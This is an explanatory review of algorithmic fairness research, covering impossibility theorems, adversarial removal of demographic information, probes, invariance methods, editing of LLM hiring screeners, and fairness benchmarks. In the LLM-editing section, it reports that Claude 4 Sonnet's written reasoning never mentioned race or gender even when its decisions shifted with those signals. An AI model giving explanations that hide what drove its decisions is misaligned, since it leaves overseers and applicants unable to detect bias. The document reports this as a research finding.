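Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for three conditions on scores. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive. Positive people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negative people. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

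The proof can be very short. Suppose that qualified people have an average score of a in both groups and unqualified people an average of b. Calibration makes a group's overall average equal to its base rate, so in the example

0.5 = 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.3 = 0.3a + 0.7b.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means a score of 1 for every qualified person and 0 for everyone else. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would allow other solutions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so the theorem also applies to a judge's own estimates.

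Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. For example, suppose the scores are calibrated, the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the groups' average scores may differ by up to 0.05 among the qualified and among the unqualified. Within each group, qualified people must then score at least 0.75 higher on average than unqualified people, and few predictions about human behavior come close to that gap.

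Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is therefore

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, and then the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a lottery would. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s.

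Matsui Smola and Smola also show what a developer gives up in a compromise. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. To reduce this total from 12 points to six in the example, a developer would have to accept a model with TPR − FPR of at most 30 points instead of 60.

The paper's main theorem shows that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every criterion on a finite list must still fail some other criterion. The failed criterion may be a comparison that nobody has reason to care about. In the paper's COMPAS data, just two well-chosen comparisons left a difference too small to measure.

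### How much unfairness has to go somewhere

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the question of whether all the criteria can hold with the question of how far they must fail. Their result applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (A's share of the positives − A's share of the negatives).

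Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in average score between members of A and B with the same label. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in the share of positives between members of A and B with the same score. MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between score and label.

In the two-group example, replacing each decision with the overall share of qualified people among those who received it gives an MSE of 0.156. Group A makes up 62.5% of the qualified people and 41.7% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.208, so the right-hand side is 0.156 × 0.208, or about 0.032. The error rates are equal, so imbalance is zero and the whole amount appears as miscalibration. Changing the model without changing its MSE can shift this amount between miscalibration and imbalance but cannot reduce it, and the amount is larger for a less accurate model.

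Elzayn and Goldin tested corrections from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew as accuracy fell. This is a good argument for improving the data before adjusting the model. However, a small total does not show that a model is fair. The terms in the total can be positive or negative, so a bias against one group in part of the data can cancel a bias against the other group elsewhere.

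### The price of demographic parity

Demographic parity also sets a minimum on errors. When base rates differ, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least that difference, a known bound that Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*

The proof takes three steps. Suppose the model selects a share s of each group. If it made no errors in A, it would select exactly the share p_A, and each error moves the selection rate by only one person. A's error rate e_A is therefore at least |s − p_A|. In the same way, e_B is at least |s − p_B|. Adding the two gives

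e_A + e_B ≥ |s − p_A| + |s − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2, even for a developer who knows exactly who is qualified. Selecting 50% of each group means accepting 200 unqualified people from B. Selecting 30% means rejecting 200 qualified people from A, and selecting 40% means 100 errors in each group. As Parikh and colleagues point out, all the errors may fall on one group. If B were much smaller than A, selecting 50% of each group would produce the fewest errors overall, but they would all be in B.

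The bound gives the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates, not how much parity would increase it. The example's model already has an error rate of 20% in each group, for a sum of 0.4, so the bound alone does not show that parity would make the model less accurate. In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, closing a 20-point gap in selection rates raised the error rate by only one point.

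### Ways around the conflict

The theorems apply both criteria to the same output, but many risk tools produce a score and a decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates.

The two-group example contains such a case. People the model selects could receive a score of 0.80 in A and 0.63 in B, and those it rejects 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. These scores are calibrated, because each equals the share of qualified people among those who receive it. A cutoff of 0.5 for everyone reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because qualified people's average score is 0.68 in A and 0.52 in B.

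The arrangement depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, the decision maker would reject everyone in group B. In general, among the people selected from each group, the share who are qualified must be at or above the cutoff, and among those rejected it must be below the cutoff. More informative data make this easier to achieve.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender using data from a US household survey, with the aim of equalizing true-positive rates between more and less educated applicants:

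| | True-positive rate, more educated | True-positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal true-positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Leaving out the sensitive features was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups. A drawback of the new method is that it changes some scores at random. It also doesn't resolve the conflict in Chouldechova's equation, because equal error rates still require unequal predictive values.

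Another way to reduce the conflict is to accept small differences between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed two groups' false-positive rates, false-negative rates and predictive values to differ by up to five percentage points each. They found many combinations of rates that meet all three limits when base rates differ by less than 20 points.

A gap within a tolerance set in percentage points can still be large in relative terms. Suppose a model finds 80% of the qualified people in A and 85% in B, and wrongly selects 10% of the unqualified people in A and 5% in B. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the predictive values are 89% and 88%, so the model meets all three criteria within the tolerance. But it selects unqualified members of A twice as often as unqualified members of B, about the same ratio that ProPublica objected to. The same tolerance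 isn't enough for the original model to pass. Even if it found 85% of the qualified people in B and wrongly selected 15% of the unqualified, its predictive value there would be 71%, against 80% in A.

Bell and colleagues also searched real data for sets of people that a model with a predictive value of 70% could select while keeping the three gaps small. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam with base rates of 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones, such sets existed at nearly every size. For the Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 10.7% for male students and 4.3% for female ones, they found none. The base rates are fewer percentage points apart in the language exam, but Chouldechova's equation uses the odds p/(1 − p), which differ by a factor of 2.7 in that exam and 1.7 in mathematics. Because the search chose people using their true outcomes, it proves that suitable selections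 exist, but a trained model might not find them.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together when people adjust their behavior to the decision rule, even if the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect rule can satisfy both criteria only if the groups end up with the same base rate. That might be possible for tax compliance, where the chance of an audit affects what people do, but the result offers little help with predicting a disease.

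Finally, the theorem does not automatically extend to outcomes that are amounts instead of yes or no, so the conflict may disappear there. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, borrowers repay any fraction of a loan, with all fractions equally likely. Those who repay more than half get a score of 0.75, and 90% of them are in group A. The rest get a score of 0.25, and 10% of them are in group A. Group membership makes no other difference. The score is calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same fraction get the same score, although A repays more on average. The example is artificial because the score never puts a borrower in the wrong half, and Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility returns.

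### Which criterion should give way

These results do not show which criterion to give up. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that calling the conflict a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both criteria matter morally, and argues that equal false-positive rates are not a measure of fairness.

The argument for comparing error rates across groups starts from the people who are misclassified. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a tool that works well for judges can look very different to defendants whom it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if people who do not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant the difference.

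Chouldechova connects this to punishment. If everyone with the higher-risk label got a sentence 12 months longer than everyone else, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 12 × 0.214, or about 2.6 months, more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Equal predictive values would not reduce this difference.

Error rates can differ between groups even if a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns people at the margin, such as the least qualified person selected from each group, but an error rate also depends on people far from the margin, where groups usually differ.

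In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, the scores are true probabilities and everyone faces the same cutoff of 0.5. Yet the false-positive rate is 33% in A and 19% in B, because more of A's applicants have scores above the cutoff. Making the rates equal would require treating people differently even when they have the same chance of being qualified. On this view, a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate but is not wrong in itself.

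That is a strong objection to treating every gap as discrimination, but it assumes that the scores use the relevant information, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose a lender gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.3, matching the base rates. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.4 rejects every member of B, including the 300 who are qualified. The abstract of Goel's talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* concedes that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions, and recommends treating people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. A lender who could easily have collected better data about B would fail that standard.

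Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that almost none of the usual criteria are necessary for fairness. Imagine that each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the room plays no part in them. Hedden chooses the coins as follows and assumes that they land exactly as often as their labels imply:

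| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins landing heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm in Hedden's example fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the 11 criteria Hedden considers, it meets only calibration within groups. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that failing the other ten cannot by itself make an algorithm unfair.

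One response is that people differ from coins in ways that matter morally. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a paper with Viganò, Heitz and Loi which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence how anyone behaves. The reply is that a single counterexample shows that a criterion isn't always necessary.

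That is correct, but a criterion that fair predictions about coin flips can violate may still be a sensible requirement where past discrimination has shaped people's records. Hedden accepts that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. Some of the remedies Hedden suggests are outside the algorithm. Society can change the background conditions, or decision makers can use different risk cutoffs for different groups. Using different cutoffs is a form of post-processing, so Hedden's position allows some of the same interventions as the criteria it rejects.

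Calibration has critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, so it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Everyone also belongs to many groups, so a score may be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for young Black women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

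All of these arguments assume that the labels are accurate. For COMPAS, the label was a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that demographic parity, unlike equalized odds, does not require reliable data on true outcomes, and this is the best argument for parity.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that B really has 500 qualified people but past managers failed to recognize 200 of them. Selecting 50% of each group then produces an error total of at least 0.2 when measured against the records. That minimum error comes entirely from the faulty labels, because a developer who knew who was really qualified could select 50% of each group without a mistake.

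But doubting the labels doesn't show that the true base rates are equal. If B really had 400 qualified people, equal selection rates would still cause errors, though fewer than the records imply. Bargh recommends checking for unequal base rates before enforcing parity. The case for parity is therefore stronger in hiring than in predicting a disease such as breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men.

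## Experiments on removing group information from a model

Training a model against an adversary that examines its representation is meant to remove all information about the protected attribute from that representation. In experiments, much of this information usually survived. Removing the information made some models fairer and others less fair, depending on the data and the fairness criterion.

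### Testing with a fresh model

A probe is a new model trained to predict the protected attribute from a finished model's representations. The researcher freezes the finished model, records its representation of each person, trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the attribute better than chance, the representations still contain group information.

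Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on a model that read tweets with the emojis deleted and predicted whether those emojis were positive or negative. The protected attribute was race, and the data set's race labels were inferred from the tweet's wording and the author's location. The two groups were equal in size, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

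| | Accuracy at guessing race |
|---|---|
| Model trained directly to predict race | 83.9% |
| Probe, without adversarial training | 64.5% |
| Adversary, during adversarial training | 49.0% |
| Probe, after adversarial training | 56.0% |
| Probe, on tweets not used in adversarial training | 59.7% |

A developer who looked only at the adversary's accuracy would have concluded that the race information was gone. Adversarial training removed even less information on a second data set. The probe's accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age, although the adversary's accuracy was again close to chance.

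Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight, and trained several at once. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed all the information. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a method that protected demographic attributes better than earlier methods on eight data sets, though the proof that it removes all the information holds only under certain conditions.

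### Why defeating one adversary is not enough

In the tweet experiment, the probe and the adversary had the same architecture and the same data, so the probe's success cannot be explained by greater power. Elazar and Goldberg also found that adversarial training had not fully removed group information even from the tweets used in training. New probes could still recover race, gender and age from those tweets, with accuracies of 58% to 64%. Rare words may partly explain this. They were more common in tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly, and training may have updated their representations too seldom to remove their association with a group.

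A more general problem is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The adversary learns that positive means A. Training can then swap the signs, which makes every prediction wrong until the adversary learns the new rule, and then the signs can swap again. The adversary's average accuracy could stay near 50% even though the number always identifies the group. A probe trained on the frozen representation would learn the current rule and be right every time.

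Group information is completely removed only if even the best possible adversary fails to recover it, as in the proofs described earlier. A failed probe doesn't prove removal either, so researchers need to try several kinds of probe.

Parikh and colleagues used probes to test whether an adversary had removed demographic information from models trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, where 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation. Across eight adversary strengths and five random starts, probes still recovered demographic information, with an AUROC of about 0.95 for sex. Yet in models that detected edema (fluid in the lungs), the standard adversary left a selection-rate gap of only 0.07 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.03. Small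 gaps in a model's decisions are therefore poor evidence that its representation contains no group information.

The researchers also compared 51 configurations of removal methods on the edema task, running each once. In one family of methods, linear probes were near chance, while nonlinear probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91. A method called Obliviator brought the strongest probes down to about 0.5, but the AUROC for diagnosing edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. A model that gave every patient the same output also passed the removal test, so removal alone is a poor goal. One group of several adversaries came close, with a probe AUROC of 0.52 on the test data, but it did not meet the researchers' criterion on separate development data.

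Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in models that predict the age of mice from gene activity. The adversary was trained to predict attributes such as sex, tissue and data source. To keep the adversary strong, the researchers updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the representation. A simple linear probe could still recover considerable information about these attributes, though usually less as the adversary's weight increased. The researchers point out that if an attribute is correlated with the target, hiding it completely can conflict with predicting the target well.

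### Two kinds of invariance

Parikh and colleagues distinguish two goals that "removing group information" can mean. Marginal invariance requires the representation, Z, to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Z | G = A) = P(Z | G = B).

Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label:

Among cases with the same value of Y, whether 1 or 0, Z has the same distribution in group A as in group B, or P(Z | Y = y, G = A) = P(Z | Y = y, G = B).

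If decisions depend only on the representation Z, marginal invariance of Z implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. When base rates differ, the theorems in the previous section rule out a useful representation with both kinds of invariance.

In the hiring example, 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B are qualified. A representation that records only who is qualified fully meets the class-conditional requirement. But a probe that predicts A for every qualified person and B for everyone else is right about 1,200 of the 2,000 people, or 60%. Removing that clue would blur the difference between qualified and unqualified people. The strongest point in Parikh and colleagues' case against removing all group information is therefore that a probe's success doesn't show that a model is misusing group membership.

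### Seven tasks

To test the argument, the researchers needed a method that removed more information than their adversaries had removed. Their main results use normalizing flows, reversible transformations of the data whose output distributions can be calculated. Training makes the groups' distributions match. If the calculated distributions describe the data accurately, they also give an upper limit on how well any probe could do. On Dutch census data, that limit was 51%, almost chance. The results are therefore evidence about invariance as a goal, not about how adversarial debiasing performs.

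The experiments included 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on two X-ray tasks. In some runs, the researchers removed positive examples from the group with the lower base rate to widen the gap between the groups' base rates. The table shows the results with half of those positives removed. Each cell gives the averages for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

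| Task | AUROC | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census (occupation, by sex) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime (violent crime, by racial makeup) | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit (default, by sex) | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
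| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema (by sex) | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart (by sex) | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch task, predicting whether someone has a high-level occupation, shows the clearest harm. Marginal invariance reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.01, but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. On average, the model overestimated women's chances by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by the same amount. Even with no positives removed, at the natural base rates of 33% for women and 63% for men, the equalized-odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27.

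Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information can create new bias. The equalized-odds gap grew on four tasks but shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. A likely reason is that equal error rates require a certain gap in selection rates, which the class-conditional results roughly indicate. On the Dutch data, ordinary training produced a selection-rate gap of 0.30, close to the indicated 0.27, so reducing it to 0.01 moved the model far from that value. On the edema task, ordinary training produced a gap of 0.15, well above the indicated 0.05, so reducing it to 0.01 brought the model closer.

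Varying the strength of marginal invariance on the edema task supports this explanation. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 with ordinary training to 0.02 at medium strength, then rose to 0.05 at the strongest setting. But the explanation doesn't fit the results on Adult, where the gap should have shrunk but grew instead.

The results also depend on the cutoff. Those in the table use the cutoff that maximizes the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates on validation data. At a cutoff of 0.5, marginal invariance increased the equalized-odds gap on only one of the five tabular tasks, the Dutch data. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06, but the model then selected few people from either group, which makes most gaps small.

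Class-conditional invariance looks better in the table, where it had the smallest equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. However, the paper's run-by-run figures for the tabular tasks don't match these averages. On Adult, they show equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 in all three runs, compared with an average of 0.08 in the main results. If the run-by-run figures are right, the method made that gap worse. The X-ray results are the better evidence for class-conditional invariance because they don't have this discrepancy.

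Class-conditional invariance can also hide real differences among people with the same label. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the method has to give patients with different levels of severity the same representation.

Parikh and colleagues still see no reason to prefer marginal invariance. Unreliable labels are one, because class-conditional invariance uses the labels to compare the groups and marginal invariance doesn't. But a developer who wants demographic parity because the labels are unreliable may not need to change the whole representation. On the Dutch data, equalizing only the distribution of final scores gave the same near-zero selection gap with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71.

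### When base rates change

Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds after base rates change if people with a given label in a given group have the same distribution of features as before. Marginal invariance does not, because a group's overall distribution combines its positive and negative members in proportions set by the base rate.

The model in the hiring example has the same error rates in both groups. If half of each group were qualified, it would select 50% of each. If only 30% of group B were qualified, it would select 38% of B, which would violate demographic parity. It would still satisfy equalized odds because its error rates would not change.

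The researchers found this pattern when they trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data where the rates differed more and more. With marginal invariance, the selection-rate gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end), while the selection-rate gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

This is an advantage for a model that will be used in several places or for many years, but the assumption behind it can fail. Parikh and colleagues mention that updated diagnostic criteria could change base rates. If the new criteria add milder cases, the typical patient with a positive label also changes, and the guarantee no longer applies.

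### Erasure without an adversary

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method from 2023, avoids the instability of adversarial training. It uses a formula to transform the representation in one step so that the groups' averages are identical. No linear classifier can then recover the attribute from the data used for the calculation, but nonlinear patterns may remain.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the representations of two medical image models, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. These are the AUROCs of probes for sex on the CheXpert X-rays:

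| | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |

For RAD-DINO, the nonlinear probe still identified sex almost perfectly after erasure. The linear probe also stayed above chance, possibly because the researchers calculated the transformation on individual images but tested it on each patient's average.

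Askari and Golnari found that erasure, though incomplete, narrowed an important age gap in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls sick patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients under 40 was originally 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, and erasure reduced the difference to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnostic AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. However, with BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it.

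These results count against any general claim that removing group information harms fairness. They also fit Parikh and colleagues' suggestion that models often encode more group information than they need, so removing some of it can help. But the results come from only three random starts, and the researchers included the test patients when calculating the transformation, which a hospital could not do for future patients.

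### Editing language models used for hiring

Large language models can also screen job applicants, and researchers have tried to remove group information while such a model is running. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with four openly available models. They first ran each model on short artificial scenarios that signaled different races or genders. The difference between the two groups' average internal values gave a direction u associated with race, and they found another for gender in the same way. They then changed every internal vector v to

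v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the vector's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 and 1, for example, the edit would move every vector to 2 along that direction and leave its other components unchanged.

The test used real résumés that differed only in names signaling race or gender. With instructions not to discriminate, the models showed little bias in a simple setting. But Mistral Small's racial gap in interview recommendations rose from 2 to 11 percentage points when the researchers added the name, location and culture of a real company such as Meta. The bias favored Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of what Wilson and Caliskan found with résumé-matching models. For 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, its written reasoning never mentioned race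 or gender, so its explanations did not expose the bias.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one point. It also worked when the researchers removed names and signaled race only through membership in the alumni group of one of two historically Black or two predominantly white colleges. The researchers had found the direction using different data, so this is good evidence that the edit affects something more general than a reaction to particular names. On a general knowledge test, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, while the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

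An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, reduced racial bias by only about half in two smaller language models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. Karvonen and Marks's better results may be due to their method or to their larger models, since the two studies differ in both.

Editing a model after training has an advantage over removing information beforehand, because the model can no longer learn to pass on the information in another way. For this reason, Tong and colleagues had to set gendered concepts to zero at test time instead of deleting them and retraining their image classifier.

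Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender information from influencing decisions, not to remove it from the models. They did not train probes on the edited models, so their results don't show that the information was gone. They also did not compare error rates between groups, because the résumés had no labels showing who was qualified. Their experiments show that candidates who differed only in the demographic signal received more equal treatment. This result is narrower than demographic parity or equalized odds, but closer to what an individual applicant would want to know.

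## Benchmarks of accuracy against group gaps

A benchmark runs several methods on the same data and records each resulting model's accuracy and the gap it leaves between groups. Suppose model X has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.20, model Y has 80% and 0.05, and model Z has 79% and 0.10. Y is better than Z on both measures, so there is no reason to use Z. The choice between X and Y depends on how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. X and Y form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. A method does well if its models lie on or near this frontier.

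The frontier can mislead if the methods start from different base models. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, usually predicts better from tables of data than logistic regression does. If a researcher applies a constraint to gradient boosting and group-specific cutoffs to logistic regression, the constraint may look better only because boosting predicts more accurately.

Comparing accuracy can also mislead if the methods meet the fairness requirement to different degrees. In the earlier example with 2,000 applicants, cutoffs that removed the gap had an error rate of 26%, while allowing a five-point gap lowered it to 25.75%. A new method with a five-point gap and a 25.8% error rate would look more accurate than the exact cutoffs, but cutoffs that allowed the same gap would make fewer errors. Popular software offered no efficient way to relax equalized odds with cutoffs,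 so researchers usually compared their approximate methods with exact cutoffs.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to remove both distortions. (Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper that proposed the cutoffs.) They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each. They ran every task with four racial groups and again with two, and added a medical survey of about 49,000 records. That makes 11 settings on six datasets, with 1,000 models in each. The procedure has five steps:

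1. Train 50 versions, with randomly chosen settings, of each of 20 algorithms. Four are ordinary learners, and the rest combine a learner with one of five fairness methods, including two forms of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction.
2. "Unprocess" every model on separate validation data. This means dropping the fairness requirement and choosing, for each group, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors.
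3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. For each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, find the group-specific cutoffs for that one model that make the fewest errors.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Unprocessing shows how good a constrained model's scores are. Suppose a model for the 2,000 applicants uses the earlier cutoffs of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Unprocessing restores the most accurate cutoff, 0.5 in both groups, which brings back the unconstrained model's 20-point gap and 25% error rate. The constraint therefore changed the decisions without making the scores better or worse.

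In step 4, slack lets each group have its own true-positive and false-positive rates, as long as no two groups differ by more than the limit on either rate. Finding the best pair of rates for each group is a linear program, which a computer solves here in seconds. A little slack can also make the lottery between two cutoffs unnecessary.

In all 11 settings, applying cutoffs to the most accurate model gave accuracy equal to or higher than that of every other model at every size of group gap, within the 95% margins of error. The evidence is weaker for the medical survey, where the margins were widest.

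On three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method combined with gradient boosting, so training an ordinary model and then adjusting it was not always best. The fairness methods helped by producing better scores, and the cutoffs applied afterward made the best use of those scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may predict better simply because they use far more computation.

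### When cutoffs should win, and when they fail

Hardt and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, predicted this outcome, since it shows that cutoffs on a nearly optimal score are nearly optimal under equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting gets close enough to the optimal score on large tabular datasets.

They also cite counterexamples by Woodworth and colleagues, in which particular loss functions or restricted models make cutoffs a poor choice. Suppose, for example, that half of each group is qualified, group A makes up 80% of applicants, and the learner may use only one of two inputs. Input u classifies 90% of A correctly but is no better than chance in B. Input v classifies 75% of each group correctly, with equal error rates. Ordinary training picks u, for an accuracy of 82%. But equalized odds then requires decisions in A to be as random as those in B, which cuts accuracy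 to 50%. Training under the constraint would pick v, for an accuracy of 75%. A learner that can combine u and v avoids the problem.

The experiment also did not test adversarial debiasing, used no image or text data, and considered only one fairness criterion, equalized odds. Because the cutoffs depend on the group, a lender barred from using race in its decisions cannot apply the result.

The older view that training under a constraint works best persists. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, states that such methods typically achieve the best trade-off because they optimize accuracy and fairness together. That reasoning is weak when the scores are already good, since choosing cutoffs also optimizes both. Training methods do seem to work better than changing the data beforehand. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that training methods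 tended to beat its own pre-processing method, and pre-processing also did poorly in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Combining a training method with cutoffs adds little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

Cutoffs can still fail to reduce group gaps in ordinary use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version to eight evaluations, from bail to farm loans. The cutoffs reduced the selection gap in nine of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in three of the four where it started below 0.05. Each of the five failures with large initial gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on data that the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had used separate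 data from the start, so the two results are compatible. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law-school records, so the counts are not fully independent.

### Where adversarial methods rank

In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared methods that act during training, including adversarial ones, in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. With most methods, a stronger setting narrowed the gap between groups with some loss of accuracy, so a developer could choose the compromise. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were widely scattered and did not reliably move in either direction when the setting changed.

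This is a serious practical drawback, but it may not apply to every adversary. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal, which lacks the projection in Zhang and colleagues' rule. LAFTR, Madras and colleagues' method, places the adversary on the representation, and its gaps varied least during training of all the methods tested. A method without an adversary had the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images. It uses a formula called HSIC to penalize statistical dependence between the predictions and the group.

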